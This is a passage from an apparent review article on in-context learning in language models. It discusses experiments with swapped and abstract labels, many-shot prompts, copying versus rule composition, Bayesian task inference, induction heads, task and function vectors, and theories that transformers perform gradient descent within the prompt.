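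How much size mattered depended on the task. On SST-2 and three other datasets, even small models could beat guessing without many demonstrations. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM's two smaller models did no better than guessing with eight demonstrations per label, while the largest did much better. Similarly, among OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in computer code, code-davinci-002 scored above 80% on RTE and on a hate-speech dataset, while two others did no better than guessing.

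One likely reason is that sentiment is easy to detect, so the demonstrations only have to attach two new names to a distinction the model already makes. In RTE, the model first has to infer that the labels depend on how the two sentences are related, without an instruction or a meaningful label to indicate this.

Wei and colleagues also tested linear classification, in which the input is a list of numbers and the label depends on whether a weighted sum of them passes a threshold. Large enough models could do this too. The experimenters had just made up the rule, so the models cannot have learned its weights from their training text. This makes the result better evidence of learning from the prompt than the results from renaming "positive" and "negative".

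Instruction tuning had opposite effects on the two tests. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after further training on many tasks written as instructions, some with demonstrations. With "foo" and "bar", its 8-billion-parameter version scored 9.6 points higher than the base model of the same size and almost matched the 62-billion-parameter base model. With swapped labels, no Flan-PaLM model fell below 50%. The extra training improved the models' ability to pick up a mapping from demonstrations, but strengthened their prior about what the label words mean even more.

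This may not hold for every kind of instruction tuning, since text-davinci-002 was instruction-tuned and followed swapped labels more closely than any PaLM model did. Training can also restore the ability. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, describes further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels. At every size, the resulting models followed swapped labels much better than instruction-tuned ones, although their training included no swapped labels.

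### Recognition and learning at different sizes

Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3 and two Meta model families, LLaMA and OPT, on 16 classification datasets with three kinds of labels. Random labels allow only task recognition, abstract labels (numbers, letters or symbols, with no instruction) require task learning, and correct labels allow both.

Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, was about 10 points better than guessing after eight demonstrations. Accuracy with abstract labels rose steeply with model size, and extra demonstrations helped the large models but not the small ones. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models did much better with abstract labels than with random ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that even small models can recognise a task, but learning a new mapping requires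 scale.

The flat scores that models of different sizes get with random labels are weaker evidence about task recognition than they seem. Larger models make more use of the labels, so random labels should also mislead them more. This could cancel out any improvement in recognising the task.

With abstract labels, which have no meaning relevant to the task, accuracy rose more steeply with model size for classifying sentiment than for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, much as Wei and colleagues found. Among these labels, numbers and letters worked better than symbols such as "@" and "#", perhaps because numbers and letters are more common in the training text.

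The two studies seem to disagree about GPT-3. Pan and colleagues found that with only 16 demonstrations, the 175-billion-parameter model did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones, which makes it one of their clearest cases of task learning. Wei and colleagues called the same model small because swapped labels only reduced its accuracy to chance.

The results are compatible because using "negative" to mean positive conflicts with what a model learned in pretraining, which makes that mapping harder to learn than using "1" to mean positive. GPT-3 could apparently learn a mapping when its prior favoured neither label, but not when the prior favoured the wrong one. The demonstrations still affected GPT-3 when its score fell to chance, since a model that ignored them would have kept its usual score.

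Pan and colleagues' result is also a little less impressive than it sounds, because their average includes tasks, such as textual entailment, on which GPT-3 does poorly with correct labels, and a low score is easier to match.

### How much of the prior remains

Kossen and colleagues also measured the entropy of each prediction, because accuracy may not show how sure a model is of its answers. For two labels, entropy ranges from 0 (certain) to 0.69 (evenly split).

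The flipped-label test used the same LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models as the random-label test. The swapped label counted as correct, so a score above 50% means the model followed the demonstrations. Scores rose well above 50%, but the models remained less certain than they were with ordinary labels, and this gap stopped shrinking as the number of demonstrations grew.

On SST-2, the gap in entropy was 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 0.17 for the 70-billion-parameter version. If a model were certain with ordinary labels, a gap of 0.52 would mean it gave one label a probability of about 79%, and a gap of 0.17 would mean about 96%. The 70-billion-parameter model had therefore nearly overcome its prior on this task. But larger models did not always have smaller gaps. On AG News, which has four topics, the gap grew from 0.75 to 1.00 between the same two models, and on SST-2 the larger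 Falcon model had a bigger gap than the smaller one.

Kossen and colleagues reject Wei and colleagues' claims that large models can override their priors and that small models do not change their predictions. The first disagreement is partly about what "override" means. Wei and colleagues count a prior as overridden when the model gives the swapped answer most of the time, while Kossen and colleagues expect the model eventually to become as certain with swapped labels as it is with ordinary ones. The disagreement about small models is more substantial, but it could be explained by Kossen and colleagues' use of either newer models or, in many cases, more demonstrations.

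When the labels were "A" and "B", the models learned them equally well whichever letter stood for "positive". They needed more demonstrations than with the ordinary labels but fewer than with the swapped ones, as one would expect if the prior helps with ordinary labels, hinders with swapped ones and is irrelevant to the letters.

In another experiment, the labels changed partway through the prompt. Some prompts began with ordinary labels and then swapped them, some did the reverse, and some alternated. Even at the point where all three kinds of prompt had shown equal numbers of ordinary and swapped labels, the models' answers differed, and they tended to follow whichever relation between inputs and labels had come last. Zhao and colleagues had found a different effect of recency, a tendency to repeat the recent labels themselves.

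In Kossen and colleagues' tests, telling the model that the labels were swapped improved its predictions when there were few demonstrations, but eventually stopped making a difference as more were added. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, gave a similar instruction to models that they were also fine-tuning on swapped answers, and accuracy improved significantly.

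### Small models with eight swapped examples

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the flipped-label test on eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B against the true labels, with either eight demonstrations in the prompt or none.

| Task | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
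|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 69.2 | 64.6 | 44.7 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |

The model's score on the film reviews fell to about chance, much as GPT-3's had. On QQP, it scored far higher with swapped-label demonstrations than with none, so the examples there probably helped by clarifying the task.

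Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn swapped labels. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this measure counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one. With two labels, no answer can match both, so any model would score zero, even one that followed the demonstrations perfectly.

The accuracy figures are more informative, though they don't support such a strong conclusion either. On the film reviews, one swapped demonstration lowered the model's accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so it may well have continued to fall with more swaps. The prompts also included an instruction to classify the sentiment, which contradicted the demonstrations. Wei and colleagues' bare template had no such instruction, so part of the difference between the studies may come from the prompt format.

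All the models discussed so far are transformers, in which each token can draw directly on every earlier token. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) also tested state-space models, which compress the earlier text into a running summary, and hybrids of the two designs. The seven models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. When Wang, Tse and Zhu swapped the answers in both the demonstrations and the test questions, every model did better with demonstrations than without, and the transformers improved most as the number of demonstrations grew.

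Wang, Tse and Zhu take this as evidence that all the models can learn new associations from a prompt. However, improving on the score without demonstrations is too weak a test. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of two-way questions right. If the experimenter swaps the correct answers and provides no demonstrations, it scores 20%. Demonstrations that only made its answers random would raise the score to 50% without any learning. To show learning, the score would also have to exceed chance.

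### Would hundreds of examples be enough?

Kossen and colleagues' models had context windows of only a few thousand tokens, so the gap they found might close with a much longer prompt. Agarwal and colleagues studied prompts with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). According to de Wynter, extra demonstrations improved performance on language and non-language problems, though the main results came from a single model.

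One of the non-language problems gives the model a string of 20 zeros and ones. After each digit, the model has to write whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. For a string beginning 1, 0, 1, 1, the answers would be odd, odd, even, odd. An answer counts only if all 20 steps are right, so guessing would succeed about once in a million tries.

Bornschein and colleagues reran this task. With 100 demonstrations, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% of the strings completely right, which agrees with the original result. If errors are independent, that requires getting about 92% of the steps right. Gemma-2 27B, a smaller Google model, stayed below 2% even with 300 demonstrations, but reached 100% after fine-tuning on about 100 examples. The examples therefore contained enough information to learn the rule, and Gemma-2 could represent it, but could not work it out from the prompt.

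They found a similar but smaller difference on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that language models found difficult in 2022. The table shows average accuracy with 30 examples and with all available examples, usually 150. The prompting scores use whichever number of demonstrations worked best, up to 100, and the prompts contained no instruction.

| Model | Prompting, 30 examples | Prompting, all examples | Fine-tuning, 30 examples | Fine-tuning, all examples |
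|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 37.2 | 37.6 | 27.3 | 50.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 57.1 | 56.6 | 52.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 64.6 | 64.2 | 62.6 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 76.6 | – | – |

Adding more examples to the prompt did not help the Gemma-2 models and raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 3.8 points. Fine-tuning on the same additional examples raised scores by 10 to 23 points. With only 30 examples, prompting was slightly better than fine-tuning.

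Combining fine-tuning with demonstrations in the prompt worked better than either alone. Bornschein and colleagues fine-tuned the models on prompts that contained demonstrations, and gave them demonstrations again at test time. With 30 examples, the smallest model scored 55.3% and the largest 72.3%, about the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro with prompting alone. So a model can use demonstrations much better after some training on how to use them for the task.

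Whether a longer prompt helps also depends on the task. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) tested 11 open models on prompts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Classification improved steadily with more demonstrations. Summarisation improved more slowly as their number grew, and results for science questions and symbolic reasoning were uneven. The flipped-label tests all use classification, where extra demonstrations help most reliably, so a gap that remains after a few thousand tokens may close with more demonstrations.

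### Tasks the model cannot have seen

Kossen and colleagues wanted a task that could not have been in any training data, so two of them used their own private messages. The prompt contained messages labelled by author, and the model had to identify which of the two had written a new one. All the LLaMA-2 models did better than guessing, and the larger ones did best. Of all the models tested, only an instruction-tuned version of Falcon with 7 billion parameters failed to beat guessing.

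The models had surely learned in training that people write differently, but they could only have learned these two people's habits from the prompt. This requires more than learning which of two nonsense words means "positive", because the model also has to find which features of the messages matter. The result does not show what those features are, and they might be as simple as a favourite word or punctuation.

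In 2020, nostalgebraist suggested testing GPT-3 on "fake arithmetics" with changed rules. *MatheMagic* (2025) runs a similar test with mathematics problems that change the usual rules. The table shows average accuracy for four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | No demonstrations | 8 demonstrations | 64 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Math | 19.7 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
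| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 29.1 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Math | 19.6 | 25.3 | 20.4 |

The general 7-billion-parameter model learned something from the demonstrations and kept improving between the 8th and the 64th. The smaller models learned almost nothing. The 7-billion-parameter version trained for mathematics improved less and then lost most of its gain. Its training may have given it a stronger prior for ordinary arithmetic, or it may be worse at using long prompts. Llama 3 8B's score rose to 32.7% and then dropped sharply after 128 demonstrations. None of the models came close to mastering the new rules.

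de Wynter tested a wider range of rules. The nine tasks included deciding whether a string contains "abcabb", whether one string is another written backwards, whether a path through a maze is valid and whether a string has an even number of zeros. The inputs contained as little natural language as possible. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, all from 2023 and 2024, received up to 100 demonstrations. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled about 5% of the items, so a model that had learned a rule perfectly would score about 95%.

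With the best prompt for each task, the models averaged 94% on finding "abcabb", 80% on counting zeros and 61% on reversed strings. Guessing would score 50% on these yes-or-no tasks. The models averaged 16% on the only task without a yes-or-no answer, which was to calculate a vending machine's final balance after a series of operations. Scores also differed greatly between tasks of similar theoretical difficulty. A machine with a small fixed memory can both find "abcabb" and check a path through a maze, but the models' best scores on these two tasks were 31 points apart.

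Average accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 demonstrations, many more than most few-shot experiments use. Part of the gain came from learning the answer format. With two demonstrations and no instruction, the models averaged 16% on counting zeros, far below chance, because de Wynter marked answers in the wrong format as incorrect.

The instruction mattered less as the number of demonstrations grew. When De Wynter replaced it with random words, accuracy sometimes fell to zero with few demonstrations, but with many it came close to the accuracy achieved with the real instruction. The random words could not have conveyed the task, so the models were evidently inferring it from the examples.

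De Wynter also trained simple conventional methods, such as decision trees, on five of the tasks. On three of the five, these methods beat the language models' average with the best prompt, but they had 2,000 examples to learn from, while the language models had at most 100.

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning generalises poorly, partly because accuracy differed widely between similar tasks, and attributes this to the models' reliance on statistical regularities in the prompt. Accuracy also fell on test items less like the demonstrations, but the average fall was small except with chain-of-thought prompts. De Wynter did not test reasoning models but expects them to do better, though still unevenly.

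Two other studies also reach mixed conclusions. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) finds that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to running an independent symbolic algorithm. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* used artificial languages to compare the two methods, testing whether models assigned higher probability to valid strings than to invalid ones. Fine-tuning worked better than prompting on strings similar to the examples, and the two did equally well on less similar ones. Prompting results varied widely with model size, model family and the language's symbols.

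### Copying or combining

A correct answer can also come from copying a similar demonstration. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task on which copying and applying the rules lead to different answers. A prompt of this kind, with words made up for illustration, might look like this:

```
small lop = lop-ka
big ferd = ferd-mo
one nim = nim-ti
many tass = tass-su
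small one gorp = gorp-ka-ti
small many bix = bix-ka-su
big one yeld = yeld-mo-ti
big many plun =
```

The first four lines define an ending for each property, and the next three show how to combine them. The correct answer is "plun-mo-su". A model that copies the endings from the closest example, "big one", will write "plun-mo-ti". The words and endings change in every prompt, so a model cannot have learned the answer in pretraining.

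Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers:

P(copy) = P(copied answer) ÷ [P(copied answer) + P(correct answer)]

P(copy) is the copied answer's share of the total probability a model gives to the copied and correct answers. If the copied answer has a probability of 0.06 and the correct one 0.02, for example, P(copy) is 75%. Of 17 models, six had a P(copy) of at least 70%, eight had one of at most 30%, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the endings correctly.

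The models that copied could still use the question. They could produce combinations that the prompt had shown, but rarely the one it left out. An ordinary few-shot test would not detect this difference when the closest example happened to have the right answer.

Yang and colleagues also followed the ability through training, using saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. Early on, the model's answer depended mainly on the ending in the closest example. After somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training, it depended more on the property that the question asked for ("many" in the example above). The model did not beat guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it needed about 3.6 trillion to write the missing form without options. The model had the same number of parameters throughout, so this improvement came entirely from further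 training.

GPT-3 was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The same thresholds may not apply to it, because it differs from OLMo-2-7B in size and data, but comparing models by parameter count alone can miss a large effect of training. More training doesn't guarantee success either, since the final version in 11 of 16 other series of saved models still fell short of Yang and colleagues' standard for accuracy on the task.

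They then tried to teach the skill by further training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, with 3% of its training text replaced by artificial documents that defined endings and asked questions about them. P(copy) fell from 82% to nearly zero within 50 million tokens, and the model soon wrote almost every missing form correctly. Ordinary text that contained definitions did not have this effect. But when Yang and colleagues trained larger models on similar documents, the models did not improve on other tests of combining rules.

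Yang and colleagues produced a different skill with a second kind of training, using short exercises that a language model had rewritten from real documents. Each exercise defined a label, term or rule and then asked a question that depended on the definition. After this training, SmolLM2-1.7B improved on the unrelated-label test by 17.6 points on TREC, 17.2 on DBpedia and 3.7 on a set of Yahoo questions. It also improved with swapped labels on all three, although the exercises included neither the datasets nor their labels. On the made-up words, it copied as much as before.

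## What happens inside the model as it reads the examples?

A model that answers a few-shot prompt correctly may have recognised a task it learned in training, copied from a similar example or worked out a new rule. Researchers often cannot tell which from its score, so they have studied how the model computes its answer. Some have worked out mathematically what a well-trained model should do with a prompt, and others have replaced or removed parts of a model to see which ones its answers depend on. In ordinary language models, most of the evidence points to recognition combined with some copying from the prompt. The best evidence that a model can fit a new rule comes from small models trained to do exactly that.

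### Inferring a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, described task recognition mathematically. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the text so far what kind of document it is reading. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The same inference helps with a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". If the model infers that each line pairs a name with a nationality, it will answer "Polish".

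A model that is unsure of the task can average over the possibilities:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The sum runs over every task the model has learned. The last factor is the task's posterior probability, which is its probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the task's prior probability times the probability of the prompt under that task.

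Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give an example with two tasks that are easy to confuse, naming a country's capital and naming its largest city. "Japan → Tokyo" fits both, so it does not help to decide between them. "Australia → Sydney" fits only the second. Suppose that the capital task starts with a probability of 90% and the largest-city task with 10%. Suppose also that, under each task, the model gives that task's answer a probability of 0.8 and the other task's answer 0.05 (all these numbers are invented). After "Australia → Sydney", the two tasks have these weights:

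Largest city: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

Capital: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045

The largest-city task now has a probability of 0.08 ÷ 0.125 = 64%. If the next question in the prompt is about the USA, the probability of "New York" is 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.05 = 53%.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the largest-city task | Probability of "New York" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12.5% |
| Australia → Sydney | 64% | 53% |
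| Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul | 97% | 77% |

The examples don't teach the model anything about American cities. They only move probability from one known task to another.

On this account, an example is useful to the extent that it rules out other tasks. Tong and colleagues tested this by asking two Qwen3 models, one with nearly eight times as many parameters as the other, which sport goes with a country. When the eight examples fitted several possible rules, the smaller model scored 16% and the larger 20%. When the eight examples used distinctive national sports, which pointed to a single rule, the scores were 56% and 60%. Better examples therefore raised accuracy by about 40 points, while using the larger model raised it by about four.

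The jumps between examples in a prompt make the inference harder. A real biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each jump adds misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still succeed. Their proof assumes that documents come from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each one, and that the language model fits those documents perfectly. As the number of examples grows, the model's predictions become as good as possible if each example supplies more evidence for the right task than the jumps supply against it. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per jump.

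They also trained small models on artificial documents of this kind, built from five hidden tasks. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but not when all the training documents came from a single task or when the prompts used tasks absent from the training data. The second failure would be expected if the models were only recognising tasks from training.

In these simulations, size helped but the type of network mattered more. On one version of the data, accuracy rose from 60% to 85% as the transformer grew from 29 to 115 million parameters. An LSTM, an older kind of network, reached 96% with 28 million. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well here because they resemble hidden Markov models.

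### Why random labels need not defeat the inference

A later post on the Stanford AI Lab's blog used this account to explain why random labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments. The inputs, the label words, the format and the pairing of inputs with labels all provide evidence about the task, and random labels remove only the evidence from the pairing.

Suppose a model has to infer from labelled film reviews whether the task is to classify sentiment, with the labels "Positive" and "Negative", or to identify comedies, with the labels "Yes" and "No". Under the sentiment task, the model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. Under the comedy task, it gives "Positive" and "Negative" only 0.001 each. A correctly labelled review then multiplies the odds in favour of the sentiment task by 900, and a wrongly labelled one multiplies them by 100, so wrong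 labels weaken the evidence for that task without reversing it.

The calculation changes if the model has also learned a reversed-sentiment task, in which "Negative" means praise. A wrong label is nine times as probable under that task as under ordinary sentiment, and a right label is one-ninth as probable. Random labels roughly cancel out, so ordinary sentiment remains more probable because of its higher prior. Swapped labels all favor the reversed task, and seven of them would be enough to make it the more probable of the two even if it started at odds of one in a million.

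Real models do not switch so completely. Kossen and colleagues found that models remained less certain with swapped labels than with ordinary ones, and that adding examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. The formula predicts that doubt about the task should disappear with enough examples, so it fits this result only if the models are also worse at doing the reversed task after they have identified it.

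*AutoElicit* (2024) cites more direct evidence against the Bayesian account, from experiments in which language models violated the martingale property. Any Bayesian learner must satisfy this property when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, it means that a learner's forecast should not drift on average as the learner adds its own predictions to the data. The strong effect of reordering demonstrations is also hard to reconcile with ideal Bayesian inference, although reordering changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points even in Xie and colleagues' simulations.

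The Stanford post acknowledges that the framework covers only the effect of the training data, not the effects of model size, architecture or training objective. The framework also has trouble explaining unfamiliar tasks, such as Rong's, in which GPT-3 learned to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. The post suggests that a model might combine things it has already learned, in this case the categories and the operation of permuting labels. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because almost any new mapping can count as a combination of familiar parts. It also makes recognition harder to distinguish from learning, since finding a new combination from examples is a modest form of learning.

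### When the format itself varies

Xie and colleagues' proof assumes a fixed prompt format. In October 2026, Tong and colleagues extended the analysis to instructions that the model never saw paired with the task in pretraining. One of their examples is the Indian English use of "revert" to mean "reply", which a model trained on a lot of computer code may associate with undoing a change. For an odd instruction used consistently throughout the prompt, their bound has roughly this form:

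error ≲ β × exp(−αN + C)

N is the number of examples, α is the evidence that each example adds for the right task, and C is the penalty from the odd instruction. The constant β covers everything else that does not depend on N. Because there is only one odd wording, C stays the same however often the prompt repeats it, while the total evidence grows with N. With invented values of 6 for C and 0.5 for α, twelve examples offset the penalty and further examples reduce the error.

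If every example has its own odd wording, each one adds a new penalty along with its evidence. More examples then help only if the evidence grows faster than the total penalty, which isn't guaranteed. So a company that uses the same private label in all its records is better off than one that collects examples from several annotators with different habits.

The result for consistent wording also depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Training data cannot determine how a model should treat an instruction that never occurred with the task, so the proof assumes that the model's probabilities extend smoothly from a familiar instruction to an unfamiliar one. It also assumes that the real model stays close to the ideal one.

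Tong and colleagues illustrated the difference with three-digit addition on Qwen3-235B-A22B, using up to 50 examples. When every example used "×" for addition, the probabilities of the correct digits changed a lot at first and then settled as examples accumulated. When the symbol switched at random between "×", "/" and "−", the probabilities were still jumping after many examples. The experiment used a single sum, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it. The result agrees with Razeghi and colleagues' finding that GPT-J's accuracy kept rising with more examples when "#" consistently stood for addition. In both experiments, the model had to recognise an operation it had already learned when it was written with an unusual symbol.

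### Induction heads

The Bayesian account describes which answer a model should give, but not how a transformer would calculate it. A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer updates every token's representation, which is a long list of numbers. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies information from those with the highest weights.

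In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic studied a type of head that continues repeated patterns. Take the text "Anna Smith met Bob Jones. Anna", and treat each word as one token:

1. At "Smith", a head in an early layer copies information from the token before it. The representation of "Smith" now records that "Anna" came first, and that of "Jones" records "Bob".
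2. At the second "Anna", the induction head, which sits in a later layer, compares the current token with these records. "Smith" matches, so the head gives it most of the weight.
3. The head copies "Smith" forward, which makes "Smith" more probable as the next token.

The procedure needs two heads in different layers, and Olsson and colleagues found that ordinary one-layer models never develop it. It works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it can't rely on a list of phrases memorised in training. It can also make predictions worse, as in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley" and models with induction heads were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter".

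Across 34 models, induction heads appeared abruptly, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The models' use of context improved in the same period. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in natural-log units, so a typical 500th token then received about 1.5 times the probability of a typical 50th token. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models improved too.

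The most direct evidence comes from removing induction heads. In small attention-only models, this eliminated nearly all of the benefit of context. Olsson and colleagues had no such results for their large models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported the same test on somewhat larger models, using artificial sequences. Without induction heads, the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter models did no better than chance, and the 3 billion parameter model did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. But artificial sequences give a model few other clues, so the test probably exaggerates how much models depend on induction heads when they read ordinary prompts.

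A few-shot prompt requires more than exact copying, because the new review differs from the earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that also matched text that was similar but not identical. One of them handled a small classification task with arbitrary labels, in which a month and an animal meant 0, a month and a fruit 1, a colour and an animal 2, and a colour and a fruit 3. After a new pair such as "purple lion", the head put about 65% of its attention weight on earlier examples of the right category, which did not have to contain the same two words. A model with such heads can answer by finding a similar example and copying its label.

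This favours task learning because the mapping comes from the pairs in the prompt, although the model needs its earlier training to know that a lion is an animal. It is evidence that such heads exist, but not that they produce most few-shot answers. The measure of context use also gives reason for doubt, because it was about the same in models of very different sizes, whereas few-shot gains on many of GPT-3's tasks depended strongly on size. The two probably reflect different abilities.

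### Task vectors and function vectors

Recognition predicts something else that researchers can look for, a compact internal representation of the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found one by moving a representation from one prompt to another. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow". Their test has three steps:

1. Give the model the same examples followed by an irrelevant item, "Plum →", and record the representation of the last arrow at a middle layer. This list of numbers is the task vector.
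2. Give the model "Corn →" alone, without examples.
3. At the same layer, replace the representation of the arrow with the task vector and let the model finish.

The prompt in the third step contains no examples, so any information about the task must come from the vector. Because the vector came from a prompt about plums, it cannot contain the answer for corn. With the vector in place of examples, seven models of up to 30 billion parameters kept about 80 to 90% of their ordinary few-shot accuracy on 18 simple tasks, compared with only 10 to 20% when they had neither.

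Hendel and colleagues also put the two sources of information in conflict. They gave LLaMA examples of one task and inserted the vector of another:

| Task in the examples | Task in the vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, no vector | Accuracy on the vector's task, after insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capital letter | 92% | 77% |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95% | 78% |
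| Present to past tense | Present to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The model usually followed the vector rather than the examples, even though it could still read them. Translating the vectors into the words they most resembled produced "English" for French-to-English translation and "capital" for naming capitals, although neither word was in the prompt.

These results favour recognition. The tasks, such as plurals, opposites and capitals, were all ones a language model would have learned in pretraining, and the vector specifies which one to perform. The method does not rule out a vector for a new rule, but these experiments did not test for one. They also used only single-token answers.

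Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this information to particular attention heads. They first recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples of a task. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, replaced the output of one head at a time with its recorded average, and measured how much this helped:

effect of a head = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

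In GPT-J, the 10 attention heads with the largest effects, out of 448, were enough to build a useful vector. The experimenters summed these heads' average outputs for a task to get its function vector, then added that vector to the model's representation of the last token in another prompt. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks.

| Model | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
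|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

Todd and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly with ten proper examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Shuffled examples still show the model the format and the kind of answer required, and the vector worked much better with them than without them, as the gap between the second and fourth columns shows.

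The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given "The word 'x' means", GPT-J produced the opposite of the word 1.5% of the time without the vector for opposites and 55.2% of the time with it. Across 20 other templates without examples, adding the vector raised average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points. This variation shows that accuracy still depends on the format even when the model receives the task directly.

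Function vectors do not fit neatly into Pan and colleagues' two categories. Todd and colleagues selected the heads for restoring the pairing of inputs and answers that shuffling had destroyed. In pure recognition the pairing should not matter, but shuffling lowered accuracy from 100% on the selected questions to between 33% and 52%. GPT-J could already form opposites and plurals, though, so the pairs were evidence about which existing skill to use, just as "Australia → Sydney" was in the Bayesian example. A model can depend on correct pairs without learning a new skill from them.

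It is less clear how a model builds such a vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. If so, a single vector may hold little more information than one blended example, which would be enough to identify a familiar task but perhaps not to describe a complicated new one.

### Does the model carry out gradient descent?

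Fine-tuning updates a model's weights by gradient descent. A more ambitious theory is that a transformer does something equivalent while it reads the examples, without changing its stored weights. If so, the model would be learning the task in a strong sense.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) begins with linear regression, where the task is to find the W in y = Wx from examples. The error to reduce is:

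L(W) = (1 ÷ 2N) × Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent, with a step size η, changes W by:

ΔW = −(η ÷ N) × Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) × xᵢ

If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after one step is:

prediction = (η ÷ N) × Σ yᵢ × (xᵢ × x)

If the prompt gives two examples of the rule "double the number", 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, then for a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.4 the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct. One step is enough here only because the step size suits these numbers, and more are usually needed.

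Like attention, the last formula compares the new input with each example's input and uses the results as weights on the examples' answers. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single attention layer can reproduce a step of gradient descent exactly if it leaves out the softmax, the operation that normally makes a head's weights add up to one.

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer of this kind on regression problems, each with ten examples and a new random rule. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one step of gradient descent, even on inputs outside the range used in training. Models with several layers behaved like several steps of an improved version of gradient descent. The model cannot have memorised the rules, so this is strong evidence that it learned from the prompt. But it was trained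 only on regression problems laid out as examples, which is very different from learning to predict web pages. The researchers themselves expected their findings to explain only part of how full transformers work.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the claim for pretrained language models. They also dropped the softmax, after which the output of an attention head splits into two parts:

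output ≈ (W₀ + ΔW) × q

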